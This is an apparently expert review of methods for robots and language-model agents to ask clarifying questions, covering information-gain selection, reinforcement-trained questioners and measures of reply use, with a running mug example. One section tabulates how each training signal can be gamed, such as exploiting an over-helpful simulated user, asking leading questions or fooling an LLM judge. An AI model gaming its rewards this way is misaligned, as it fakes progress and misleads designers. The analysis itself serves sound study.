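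Taking uncertain answers into account added another 13 points (the difference between the last two rows). It helped most with celebrities, perhaps because many questions about a celebrity have no clear answer even if you know who it is.

All these models are about two years old, and the two studies disagree on whether better models need less help choosing questions. In BED-LLM's results, the gain over direct prompting was 36 points for GPT-4o-mini and 40 for the stronger GPT-4o, but 40 for the smaller Llama model and 27 for the larger one. A model from 2026 might choose good questions without any calculation, but confirming this would require a new test.

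Choudhury and colleagues also tried a less clear-cut task, in which the program could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films. A language model played each of 200 users, based on a written profile, and rated the program's ten recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations scored somewhat higher than those from direct prompting, but choosing the question with the highest answer entropy brought no improvement.

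### From text to a kitchen

All of these tests used only text, and some of the results may not carry over to a robot. A success rate measured after 20 questions is weak evidence of how good the first question was, and someone waiting for a robot to fetch a mug is unlikely to tolerate more than two or three.

Some robots already use a similar method with a fixed set of questions. The systems of Terashima et al. and Lu et al. take both the candidate goals and the predicted answers from a vision-language model's list of objects and their attributes. Neither system needs a language model to propose what to ask about, because the attributes are given.

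Letting a language model write its own questions could be useful when the difference that matters isn't on a fixed list of attributes such as colour, size and place. If one mug is metal and the person wants to heat some milk, "Is it going in the microwave?" might identify the mug and be very easy to answer. To score that question, however, the robot has to know which mug is metal, so it needs good perception as well as a good language model.

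Yuan and colleagues' robot has most of what it would need to compare questions this way. It already lists possible goals with probabilities and works out which actions suit each one. With more than two bins, it could have the model write several questions and predict the answers under each goal, instead of asking the first one the model produces.

### When the candidate goals are too alike

A language model may produce the same few goals repeatedly. Choudhury and colleagues found that their models put far too much probability on a few candidates, even with careful prompts and settings that encourage varied output. The models also suggested candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer.

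Removing the filtering and using the models' suggestions unchanged reduced success from 70.7% to 26.8%. When the list of goals was bad, calculating the gain therefore worked slightly worse than direct prompting, which succeeded 30.3% of the time.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen prompts a model ten times for the mug the person probably wants. It gets A seven times, B three times, and never C or D. Since A and B are both small, the size question appears to be uninformative and the colour question appears to settle everything. If the person then says "blue", the robot brings B, even if they wanted C.

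Removing duplicates and treating A and B as equally likely wouldn't help, because C would still be missing. Sampling again after the reply might help, since a request for blue mugs could produce C. For objects in plain view, the robot would do better to list them using its camera. Sampled goals are more useful for instructions such as "tidy the desk", where no detector can list what the person might mean.

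The wording of the prompt also matters. Kobalczyk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a "diverse, and representative" set of animals and measured how well a large collection of questions could tell the animals apart. The phrase raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 for samples of ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for samples of 30. For a sample of ten requested without the phrase, tripling the sample size therefore raised the score slightly more than adding the phrase did.

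### When people answer differently from the model

Language models or computer programs answered the questions in all of the information-gain tests above. Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with one model asking the questions and a different one answering, and it kept its advantage. This is encouraging, but two language models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person, who may not remember where an object is.

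A model predicting the reply to "Where is it?" from someone who wants C will probably assign a very high probability to "on the table" and little to "I don't remember", unless the prompt includes the fact that the person has been outside all morning. The question's estimated gain will then be 1.361 bits, compared with 0.680 bits for the forgetful person described earlier. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such replies as random noise and leave them out of their model.

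How the two methods ask for predictions also matters. BED-LLM has the model predict the answer for each goal. Predicting the goal for each answer would be mathematically equivalent if the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, but they are not, and the success rate fell to 42.2% when Choudhury and colleagues tried it. They argue that a model can give sensible probabilities for "yes" and "no" more easily than for every celebrity who might fit.

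Even with good predictions, the filter in step 6 can lose information. BED-LLM discards a goal if the reply was too unlikely under that goal, and treats the remaining goals as equally likely. Suppose a robot is choosing between a plain blue mug, which people call blue 98% of the time, and a teal one, which they call blue 40% of the time. If the mugs were equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives the plain one a probability of 0.71 and the teal one 0.29 after the answer "blue". A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would leave them at 0.5 each, while a threshold of 0.5 would rule out the teal mug. With a short list of mugs, a robot can easily apply Bayes' rule instead.

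### Bundled questions and objects that aren't there

Language models can easily write questions that ask about several things at once, and how this affects the score depends on the form of the question. Only mug C is large and blue, so with the original belief "Is it large and blue?" would yield 0.722 bits, less than asking about either colour or size alone. If the person says no, the robot can't tell which part was wrong. A robot using this score would therefore tend to reject the question.

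By contrast, a complete answer to "What colour and size is it?" would identify any of the four mugs and provide the full 1.846 bits, but some people will give only the colour. If half of them did so, regardless of which mug they wanted, the average gain would fall to 1.423 bits. This is still more than the 1 bit from asking about colour alone, provided that the robot can use a partial answer, which a program that expects both details might not be able to do.

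Penalising long questions would discourage bundling several attributes into one question. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for each question in their formula and suggest basing it on the length of the question or the expected answer, although they kept it constant in their experiments. BED-LLM uses only multiple-choice questions, which makes the answers easier to predict but doesn't prevent bundling.

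Questions about objects that aren't in the scene are less of a problem if the robot scores each question before asking it. If a model proposes "Is it the green one?" and no mug on the list is green, the predicted answer is "no" for every goal, so the question has zero information gain. Direct prompting has no comparable check to stop the robot from asking it.

The score does not rule out a question about the imaginary mug if that mug is already on the list. If a vision-language model mistakes a green bowl for a fifth mug and the robot considers all five equally likely, "Is it the green one?" appears to provide 0.722 bits of information. Yuan and colleagues' robot has a similar weakness because it takes its options from the model's descriptions of predicted results, and the researchers assume that both the predictions and the descriptions are correct.

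### The cost in computing time

Direct prompting needs one language model call per question. With 20 candidate goals and five candidate questions, explicit selection needs 100 predicted answers for each question asked, plus the calls that produce the goals and check them against earlier replies. A ten-question game needs 1,000 predictions, although many of them can run in parallel.

Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this computation negligible compared with the value of the person's answer, and expect it to matter less as models become cheaper. That is reasonable for a programming assistant, but someone standing in front of a robot might prefer an extra question if the calculation takes ten seconds.

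BED-LLM reduces computation by keeping the goals that still fit after each reply, so it has to sample fewer new ones. Where it can, it also reads answer probabilities directly from the model's output instead of sampling many replies. Letting the model choose among several questions takes even less computation, but in the Twenty Questions test it raised success only from 30.3% to 38.6%.

A robot with four mugs in view has an easier task than a program that must consider every animal. Five questions about four mugs require only 20 predicted answers. If the questions concern colour, size or place, the robot can look up the answers in its list of what it sees and use the language model only to word the question.

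## Training multimodal models to ask while they act

Calculating the best question doesn't change the language model, so the robot has to repeat the calculation every time it asks. Training can instead teach the model that controls the robot to choose good questions. Bekris and colleagues recommend this training for vision-language models, which they found tend to be overconfident in interpreting vague requests.

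A vision-language-action model produces a robot's actions from camera images and an instruction. If it writes its actions as text, it can write questions the same way. At one step it might write "pick red mug", and at another "Is it the small one?"

Deciding which questions training should reward is harder, because several may be equally good. In the kitchen with four mugs, "Is it blue?" and "Is it small?" together identify any mug, in either order. "Is it on the table?" is also a good first question, but it is useless after "Is it blue?", because the blue mugs are the ones on the table. Task success is also a poor guide to the quality of the questions, since a robot that fetches mug A without asking succeeds four times in ten, while one that asks two good questions and then drops the mug fails.

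### ASK-TO-ACT: finding the right cup

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a model of this kind on simulated tasks that they call ASK-TO-ACT. (AskToAct, without hyphens, is a separate work.) The robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar home and receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The home contains several cups, which may differ in colour, place, size or some combination, and the user wants a particular one. The robot first has to find the cups, since the right question depends on how they differ.

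At each step, the robot either asks a question or chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the sofa or picking up a cup. The simulator carries out the skills, so the tests cover the robot's decisions but not how well it grasps objects. Each question follows one of three templates. For example, the robot can ask whether the object is the red cup, whether it is on the kitchen counter, or whether it is the large one.

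The simulated user is a language model that is given the target and replies yes or no. With so few possible questions, the researchers could prepare all the answers in advance instead of running a second model throughout 50 million training steps.

The robot's own model, LLaVA-OneVision, is small, with half a billion parameters. It normally turns each image into 729 vectors. The researchers compressed these to four so that the model could take in a long history of what the robot had seen, done and heard.

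They also had to correct a bias against asking. The probability of a piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token action has a probability of 0.73 and an eight-token question only 0.43. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this disadvantage.

### Rewards written by a language model

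Before training, Llama 3 received a text description of each home, including the target. It listed the subgoals of the task and every sequence of questions that would identify the object. The robot then earned rewards by comparison with these lists:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot completes the task | 10 |
| The robot completes a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup | 2.5 |
| The robot asks a useful question | 1 divided by the number of questions needed |
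| The robot asks a question beyond its allowance | −0.05 |
| The robot takes a step | −0.01 |

The allowance is normally the smallest number of questions that would resolve the ambiguity. If a task needs three, the robot receives a reward of 0.33 as soon as it asks each useful question, even if it later fails the task. Whether a question is useful depends on the earlier answers. If four cups are on one table and the user has said no to the red one, the robot is rewarded for asking about the blue one but not for asking whether the cup is on the table.

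The penalty for an extra question is the same as in DialFRED, but the reward for completing the task is ten times larger here. An extra question therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by just over half a percentage point, compared with five points in DialFRED. This gives the robot little incentive to ask fewer questions.

### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

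For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate about 40,000 successful demonstrations. They also prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in several ways. All the tests took place in 20 homes that training hadn't included. The "new tasks" were also harder, for example with three or four colours to distinguish when training had only two. The last column gives the number of questions asked as a multiple of the number needed, first for familiar tasks and then for new ones:

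| Robot | Success, familiar tasks (%) | Success, new tasks (%) | Questions asked ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples and a text list of everything in the home | 96.2 | 94.7 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a text list of what it has found so far | 61.8 | 49.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2 | 19.8 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Supervised training, camera images | 48.2 | 34.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
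| Reinforcement training, camera images | 89.8 | 65.2 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

Reinforcement training clearly worked best among the robots that had to explore. Its leads over every rival are 40.3 and 19.1 points according to the abstract, but in the detailed results its leads over the best rival that had to explore are 28.0 and 16.0. In the first row, GPT-4o nearly always succeeded when it had a complete and accurate list, which suggests that finding and recognising the cups was a large part of the difficulty.

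The supervised robot asked too few questions on new tasks, which Ramrakhya and colleagues think may explain its lower success. The demonstrations may have encouraged this, because the language model that wrote their questions had access to the target. If the model tended to ask "Is it the green cup?" first when the user wanted the green cup, the robot would have had little practice in continuing after several "no" answers.

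The researchers also report an efficiency score. A success counts in full if the robot asked exactly the number of questions needed, half if it was one question off, and a third if it was two off. On new tasks, the reinforcement-trained robot scored 32.4 and the supervised one 26.1, a much smaller lead than it had in success rate. The reinforcement-trained robot's successes earned half credit on average, compared with about three quarters for the supervised robot's, so it used the user's time less efficiently.

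Two other rewards show how much the detailed scoring mattered:

| Training | Success, familiar tasks (%) | Success, new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward for subgoals that concern the target | 34.9 | 16.5 |
| Full reward, but the robot cannot ask | 33.7 | 22.4 |
| No training: a perfect planner fetches a random cup | 37.3 | 23.7 |
| Full reward, with questions | 89.8 | 65.2 |

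When trained with subgoal rewards alone, the robot asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed on familiar tasks but didn't learn to use the conversation, and it did no better than picking a cup at random. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding useful questions, because the full reward also encouraged the robot to search for all the cups first.

Both trained robots succeeded less often on new tasks that needed more questions. Success also fell as the robots asked more questions, up to about four for the supervised robot and ten for the other, and then rose again. The researchers take the rise as a sign that a robot that keeps asking eventually finds out what it needs. This is possible, but robots ask more when a task is going badly, so these results can't show the effect of asking an extra question.

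In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers trained robots with allowances of up to four questions above the minimum. Robots with larger allowances succeeded more often but asked more questions per task.

Llama 3's lists determined both the rewards and the simulated user's answers, in training and in testing. A mistake in a list could therefore teach the robot to ask a bad question without lowering its score. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect such rewards to be less accurate once robots can ask any question, and say that nobody yet knows how accurate the rewards must be.

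### Ask-to-Clarify: keeping the ability to talk

In ASK-TO-ACT, the simulator moved the arm. *Ask-to-Clarify* uses a real robot arm, and its model has to produce the arm's movements as well as questions. The paper finds that training the model to move the arm can destroy its ability to ask.

The system joins two networks, a dialogue model and an action model. The dialogue model, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, looks at the scene and decides whether the instruction is ambiguous. It signals its decision with one special marker before a question or another before a rewritten instruction, such as "Put the apple on the plate". It then outputs a third marker to let the arm move, or a fourth to refuse the task, for instance because the object isn't there. The action model is a diffusion network that starts with random movements and refines them step by step into a usable trajectory.

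Training has two stages:

1. The dialogue model learns from 1,150 written conversations based on 410 photographs of the robot's workspace. A much larger language model wrote them, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each has an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and a clear instruction at the end.
2. The researchers freeze the dialogue model. The action model then learns from 410 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely, together with a small adapter that connects the two networks.

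When the researchers updated even part of the dialogue model in the second stage, the robot lost its ability to clarify and failed every fruit-moving task. When they froze the dialogue model, the robot succeeded 93% of the time. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting. The second-stage demonstrations came with clear instructions, so training on them would not have rewarded the model for keeping its ability to ask.

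Freezing the dialogue model creates a different problem, because the action model has to work with whatever the dialogue model produces. A simple average of the dialogue model's output was over 95% similar across instructions for the same image, so the action model couldn't tell which fruit to move, and the arm never succeeded. The adapter uses the image to rescale and shift the representation of the instruction, which keeps the three fruits distinct.

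The researchers tested 11 tasks, with 20 trials of each. The robot had to move one of three fruits, pour from one of three cups, stack two blocks in the right order, or drop one of three cubes through a slot:

| System | Instruction it received | Successes out of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 182 |
| 72-billion-parameter dialogue model, then the action model π0 | Ambiguous | 172 |
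| π0 alone | Clear | 174 |
| 72-billion-parameter dialogue model, then ready-made movements | Ambiguous | 19 |

The first three results are too close to separate, since the lead of 8 to 10 trials is only about one standard error. Matching a dialogue model 36 times larger is still useful for a robot that has to run its own software. The researchers say the last row represents the approach of ASK-TO-ACT, but the system in that row used a prompted model and estimated object positions from camera images. Its failures show how hard it is to carry out ready-made movements in reality, but they are weak evidence about questions learned through reinforcement learning.

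Giving the robot clear instructions barely changed its success rate, so failed dialogues can't have lowered that rate much. The robot succeeded in only half of the slot trials, which required the most precise movement.

The conversations were easy by design, though. The training photographs were the opening frames of the demonstrations for these same tasks, so the robot's training had already covered the kinds of details people would leave out. Every training conversation and all 11 tasks also began with an ambiguous instruction. A robot that always asked a question would have done just as well, so the results can't show whether this one would ask unnecessary questions after a clear instruction.

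### Information gain as a reward

Neither system measures how much the robot learned from an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses that quantity as a reward for a disembodied agent that handles retail and airline requests through software tools. A small language model, the clarifier, monitors the agent's work and can ask a simulated user a question.

In training, the program knows the user's true goal as a piece of text. It has the clarifier's own model estimate the probability of that text before and after the exchange, and the reward is

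[log *p*(goal | history, question, answer) − log *p*(goal | history)] / *L*

where *L* is the length of the goal in tokens. Staying silent earns zero, a helpful exchange earns a positive reward, and one that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative one.

In the mug example, suppose the robot asks where the mug is. If the person wants D and says "in the sink", the probability of D rises from 0.1 to 1, a reward of 3.32 bits. The reward is 1.32 bits for A and 1 bit each for B and C. Weighted by the robot's original belief, these rewards average 1.361 bits, which is the question's expected information gain. Training can therefore compute the reward from one real answer at a time, without listing every answer the person might have given.

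The reward depends on a simulated user that reveals details only when a question is specific. If the user reveals the goal in reply to generic questions, the clarifier tends to earn the reward without learning to ask useful ones.

On 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the trained clarifier raised average success from 15.4% to 17.8%, a gain of three or four tasks. That is weak evidence on its own, but success also rose with each of the four other agents tested, and the average gain across all five was 3.7 points. The clarifier intervened 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training.

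A clarifier trained on another language model's judgments of its questions did as well as the one trained on information gain on shop tasks, the kind used in training. On airline tasks, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain clarifier and 14.3% with no clarifier. This suggests that the judge rewarded questions that sounded right for a shop, although the gap is fewer than five tasks.

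The researchers also dropped the second term of the formula and rewarded only the probability after the answer. Average success fell to 12.8%. The drop is puzzling because training compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation, and subtracting the same number from each can't change which is best. It may come from how that version scored silence, or from chance.

### Learning from a Bayesian questioner

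A program that calculates information gain can also be used to train a model to ask questions directly, without the calculation. This is distillation, or training a model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower or larger system.

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, start from a system that keeps a belief over possible answers to a problem and asks the question with the highest expected gain. They used its conversations about medical cases to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways, and a separate model then chose a diagnosis from each conversation:

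| Training | Correct diagnoses (%) | Distinct questions out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 2.3 |
| Copy the teacher's questions and its summary of the case | 72.9 | 5.1 |
| Then learn to prefer high-gain questions over low-gain ones | 74.8 | 7.4 |
| Or, after copying, earn rewards for reducing entropy | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Much of the gain may come from repeating fewer questions, since the untrained model typically asked only two or three different ones in 25 turns. Even the trained students repeated questions most of the time. The last two methods performed almost equally well, and all 18 training runs per method used the same 140 patients.

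Unlike the previous reward, the entropy reward does not depend on what the person actually wants. Suppose the person wants mug C but says "red" by mistake, and the robot allows for a 2% error rate. The entropy of its belief falls from 1.846 to 0.868 bits, so the entropy reward is 0.98 bits. But the probability of C drops from 0.2 to 0.008, so a reward based on the true goal is −4.64 bits.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) uses a simpler teacher, a small Bayesian program that can list every possibility in a puzzle. The student, also an eight-billion-parameter Llama, learned to work out hidden circuits, recommend films and guess words. It solved 93% of the circuits, compared with none before training, and needed 3.4 guesses per word instead of 32.

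Students trained to copy only the teacher's questions and final answers solved 92% of the circuits when the teacher had maximised information gain, but 50% when it had asked at random. When the final decision required calculation, it helped to have the student write down its belief before each question. This raised the rate at which it recommended the user's best film from 8.5% to 34.5%. In about 2% of word games, though, the student wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and repeated the same guess until the game ended. The teacher never made this mistake, so the student had no example of how to recover.

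The skill didn't carry over to a different puzzle. Li and colleagues trained students on two of the puzzles and tested them on the third, in all three combinations. No combination did reliably better than the untrained model, and one did worse.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, report slightly better transfer. They trained models to play Twenty Questions, rewarding both expected information gain and correct guesses. The models rarely guessed at first, so half of the training rewarded only correct guesses. The smaller model more than doubled its success rate and ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM, which calculates expected information gain at every turn. On medical cases they hadn't trained on, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger model's from 54.1% to 54.2%.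 These gains are too small to suggest that either model learned a general skill of asking questions.

### From puzzles to a robot

All four of these questioners work in text, and a robot would add several difficulties. The puzzle program started with a complete list of possibilities, whereas a robot builds its list from camera images and may ask about three mugs before it has found a fourth. A robot can also learn by looking, so if it turns its camera while the person is speaking, a reward for becoming more certain might credit the question with information that came from the camera. Measuring the robot's belief just before and just after the reply, using the same images both times, would avoid this.

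In simulation, the program already stores which mug the user wants. ASK-TO-ACT could therefore reward the robot according to how much its probability for that mug rises, instead of giving it a share of one point for matching Llama 3's list. The robot would still need rewards for fetching the mug, since information gain gives it no reason to move once it has identified the right one. The results of *Ask-to-Clarify* also suggest that training on movement may erase what the robot has learned about asking.

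### How each training signal can go wrong

Each signal stands in for what the designer really wants, and a model can learn to satisfy it in the wrong way:

| Training signal | What it encourages | How a robot can do well without finding out what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice | Questions like those people asked | Ask the commonest question, or stay silent wherever people settled for a guess |
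| Task success | Anything that comes before a success | Guess and be lucky, or ask without limit if questions cost little |
| A language model's judgement | Questions that the model lists or rates highly | Ask what sounds sensible, and repeat the model's own mistakes |
| Information gain, measured by the true goal | Exchanges that make the true goal more probable | Put vague questions to an over-helpful simulated user, or ask about details that make no difference |
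| Information gain, measured by entropy | Exchanges that leave the robot more certain | Ask leading questions and trust a wrong answer |

A language model is a safer judge when it has facts to check against. In ASK-TO-ACT, Llama 3 was given the target and listed the questions that would identify it, so polite wording earned no reward. The judge used to train the clarifier for shop and airline tasks scored the quality of the questions, which is easier to fake.

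Task success is the hardest reward to earn by asking irrelevant questions, provided that only the right mug counts as a success and each question carries a realistic penalty. In ASK-TO-ACT, however, the robot learned nothing from this reward alone, because a robot that never completes a task never earns it. Both Ramrakhya et al. and Hartmann et al. add a smaller reward for each useful exchange, so the robot can start learning early while most of the reward still depends on the result.

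Measuring information gain against the true goal prevents a confident mistake from earning a reward, but the reward still depends on how much information the robot gains, not whether it is useful. For example, if the record of the goal includes the mug's maker, a question about the maker earns a reward even when the robot has already identified the mug.

The simulated users also easily answer questions that people may find hard. Terashima and colleagues warn that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers and then to further questions, but a program that already knows which object is the target can answer "Where is it?" as easily as "Which colour is it?" A robot trained with it would learn to prefer asking where the object is, even with people who often forget where things are. A simulated user that forgot things at a realistic rate would correct this.

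## Using the answer and measuring what it resolved

When the person says "blue", the answer is useful only if it changes what the robot does next. That depends partly on whether the robot puts the answer into a belief, the text that a model reads, or a structured record such as a map.

### Three ways to take in an answer

A robot that keeps a belief updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule, as when "blue" ruled out the red mugs. The belief shows how much doubt remains, and a later reply can correct an earlier one. But the robot can use only the replies that its answer model covers. If the model lists only "red" and "blue", the robot can't use "the big one" in the reply "blue, the big one".

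Adding the exchange to a model's input removes this limit, because any reply can go in as text. DialFRED's performer works this way. Other systems have a language model rewrite the instruction, so that "Bring me the mug" becomes "Bring me the large blue mug". However, the model may ignore the new words, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it has. In a long task, the answer may also be hundreds of steps old by the time the robot needs it.

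If the robot keeps a structured record, the answer changes an entry that the rest of its software uses. For example, "It's on the table" could raise the priority of every table on the map until the search ends. The designer has to decide in advance what each kind of answer will change, and the robot may lose a reply that fits none of the entries.

### SAIN: a different record for each kind of answer

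Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIN*, built a system of the third kind. Its robot searches an unfamiliar home for one particular object after an instruction such as "Search for the chair". It asks three types of question:

| Type | Example | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "What does the washing machine look like?" | A list of facts about the target |
| Route | "What is the right path next?" | The priority of unexplored areas on the map |
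| Yes/no | "Is this the table you want?" | The label on one object |

The robot compares the list of facts with its own description of each likely object. A language model scores each match from 0 to 1, and two thresholds determine whether the object is rejected, pending or confirmed. The robot also uses the facts to help decide which room to search.

When the answer describes a route, a language model picks the path on the robot's map that best fits the directions. Each edge of the explored area already has a score for how promising it looks, and the robot multiplies the scores near the chosen path by up to 4. An edge that scored 0.2 can rise to 0.8 and outrank one elsewhere that scored 0.7. A weaker bonus of up to 1.5 continues in the same direction beyond the end of the path, so an answer can still influence the search several rooms later. This bonus fades as new directions arrive.

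The robot asks a yes/no question about a pending object once it is close to it, then relabels the object as confirmed or rejected.

Cao and colleagues tested the system in simulation on VL-LN Bench. Their counts of failures imply 500 tasks for each row:

| Questions allowed | Success rate (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 0 |
| One information question | 20.6 | 1.00 |
| One information, up to three route | 22.6 | 2.67 |
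| One information, up to three yes/no | 17.4 | 1.84 |
| One of each | 22.0 | 2.14 |
| One information, no limit on the others | 25.4 | 4.58 |

The single information question accounts for 9 of the 13.8 points gained, and those 9 points are nearly four standard errors. The further gain from unlimited route and yes/no questions is less certain, at 1.8 standard errors.

Adding only yes/no questions lowered success by 3.2 points. That is 16 tasks, which could be chance, but it is strange that truthful answers didn't help at all. Cao and colleagues suggest that confirming an object is useful only after the search has found plausible candidates. The way the robot records the answer could also explain the result. The oracle says yes only if the target is in view and within three metres, but the robot takes the answer to be about a particular object. If the right chair is four metres away, the oracle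 says no and the robot rejects that chair. If two chairs are close by and one is the target, a "yes" may lead the robot to confirm the wrong one.

### How a good question can still fail

"Which colour is it?" is a reasonable question about the four mugs. Suppose that the person wants C, the large blue one. The exchange can still go wrong in several ways:

| Problem | Reply | What the robot does |
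|---|---|---|
| The reply is partial | "One of the darker ones." | Finds B and C slightly more likely |
| It is off the point | "It's for my tea." | Learns nothing about the colour |
| It is wrong | "Red." | Rules out the right mug |
| It contains more than the robot asked for | "Blue, the big one." | Uses only "blue" and fetches B |
| The robot misreads it | "Not the red one." | Picks out "red" and fetches A |
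| The robot ignores it | "Blue." | Fetches A, as it would have done anyway |

A better question might prevent some of the first four problems, but it would do little for a robot that ignores replies. Robots also need to recognise when a reply doesn't answer the question. A robot that interprets "It's for my tea" as either "red" or "blue" does worse than one that keeps its belief unchanged and asks again.

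Ignoring extra information is the most wasteful of these failures, since the person has already provided it. INVIGORATE avoids this by using any words that follow the "yes" or "no".

Asking several things at once creates another chance to misread the reply. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes agents that put several questions in one message and then failed to keep track of which reply belonged to which question. If a robot asks "Is it blue, and is it small?" and hears "yes, no", it has to match each answer to the right question to find mug C. In *LHAW*, also on software agents, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model label poor questions and misread replies as separate failures. Of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked something, it found poor questions in 97% and misread replies in 30%.

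### Whether models can use a clarification

Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2023), in *'What are you referring to?'*, tested whether models that process dialogue can identify which object a customer means after a clarification. They used a dataset of conversations between a customer and an assistant in virtual clothes and furniture shops. The dataset's creators had combined computer-simulated dialogue with crowdsourcing. Scenes contained about 28 objects on average, many of them similar. In one conversation, the customer asks about "that sweater", the assistant asks "The black one?" and the customer replies "Yes exactly".

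The researchers scored four models on the customer's unclear message and again on the message that answered the assistant's question. The score was an F-score for the objects that the model picked out. The last column is the relative change:

| Model | Change after the clarification |
|---|---|
| Basic language model | −20.1% |
| Improved language model | +4.4% |
| Model with images and text | +5.4% |
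| Model also trained to predict the objects' attributes | +11.1% |

The last model's score rose from 66.9 to 74.3. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to its training on attributes, which is plausible, though the models differed in other ways too. They suspect the basic model had relied on objects mentioned earlier and couldn't carry information from one message to the next.

Clarifications about position, such as "the left shirt, next to the central rack", were the hardest. The best model scored 72.6 on these, compared with 75.7 on those about an object's own properties. When the reply referred to something said earlier, the improved language model scored 81.7 before the clarification and 82.1 after it. The clarification added almost nothing, evidently because the model had already resolved most of those references.

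The before and after scores come from different messages, which weakens the comparison. A reply like "The green dress on the right" is easier to match than "that dress", even for a model that never saw the clarification question, whereas "Yes exactly" means nothing without it. Testing the models on the reply alone would show how much they used the exchange and how much they benefited from a fuller description.

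A test of a newer model was no more encouraging. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B three small grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them. The model could choose a grid or ask for clarification, and it asked in 116 of 481 rounds. One of the researchers answered relevant questions directly and responded to overly general ones, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", with a clearer description. Only 42% of the questions were relevant.

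The model identified 90 of those 116 grids correctly from the first description alone, and 86 once it had the answers. Its confidence, measured as how often five attempts agreed, rose from 0.871 to 0.902. The drop of four grids is too small to show that the answers did harm, but the model should have done better with the extra information from a cooperative expert.

The result also varied with difficulty. When the grids were most alike, the number correct rose from 26 to 29 out of 37, and confidence stayed the same. When the grids were easiest to tell apart, the number correct fell from 36 to 33 out of 42, while confidence rose from 0.87 to 0.96. Ali and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may not use the answers well, or it may not ask for the right information. Since the researcher replaced the answers to poor questions with better descriptions, the first explanation seems to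 account for at least part of the problem.

*AQuA* (2026) reports more positive results for questions about ambiguous photographs. After one clarifying hint, two small vision-language models correctly answered 80 and 73 of 100 highly ambiguous questions. However, GPT-5 wrote the hints and a smaller version of it judged the answers. The scores alone also don't show how many questions the models would have answered correctly without a hint.

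### Grading the reply

Researchers need to know whether the person's reply contained the answer before they blame the robot for failing to use it. *Do we need to answer that question?* (Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz, 2026) uses a three-point scale that could help them check. A question scores 0 if it goes unanswered, 1 if the speakers answer it partly or state that they don't know, and 2 if they answer it fully.

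They applied it to 7,124 questions that a language model had generated about 60 recorded British conversations, from chats to committee meetings. Two annotators judged whether the rest of the conversation answered each question, and they gave the same grade 80% of the time. Because most questions went unanswered, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.53. They agreed most on grade 0 and had trouble telling a partial answer from a full one.

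Nobody in the conversations had asked these questions, so the many zeros don't show how often people would answer a robot. The difficulty of separating partial from full answers is more relevant, because it would probably affect judgements of replies to robots too. For example, "the one by the window" fully answers a question about which mug the person means only if there is just one mug by the window.

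Grade 1 also combines two replies that are very different for a robot. If the robot asks "Which mug do you mean?", the reply "a blue one" leaves 0.971 bits of entropy, while "I don't know" leaves all 1.846 bits. These replies should have separate grades.

Even a full answer may not resolve the robot's uncertainty about the goal. "Blue" fully answers "Which colour is it?" and earns a 2, but the robot still has two mugs to choose from. The scale measures only how well the reply answers the question.

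### What each measure misses

Researchers have used at least six measures of how well a question worked:

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human questions | Whether people ask such things | Other questions that would work as well, and everything after the question |
| Drop in entropy | How much surer the robot became | Whether it became sure of the right goal |
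| Probability of the true goal | Whether the belief moved the right way | Whether the robot then acted correctly |
| Success with and without the answer | Whether the answer helped to complete the task | Whether a failure came from the dialogue or, say, from the robot's grip |
| Number of questions | Part of the person's effort | How hard the questions were, and whether the robot asked too few |
| User ratings | How the exchange seemed to people | Whether the robot used the answer |

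The drop in entropy can be the most misleading. Suppose that the person wants C and says "the blue one, not the small one". A robot that understands gives C a probability of 0.97 and the other mugs 0.01 each. A robot that misses the word "not" gives B, the small blue mug, 0.97 and the others 0.01 each:

| | Robot that understands | Robot that misses "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before | 1.846 bits | 1.846 bits |
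| Entropy after | 0.242 bits | 0.242 bits |
| Probability of C before | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of C after | 0.97 | 0.01 |

By this measure, the two exchanges were equally successful, and the second robot is now too sure of itself to ask again.

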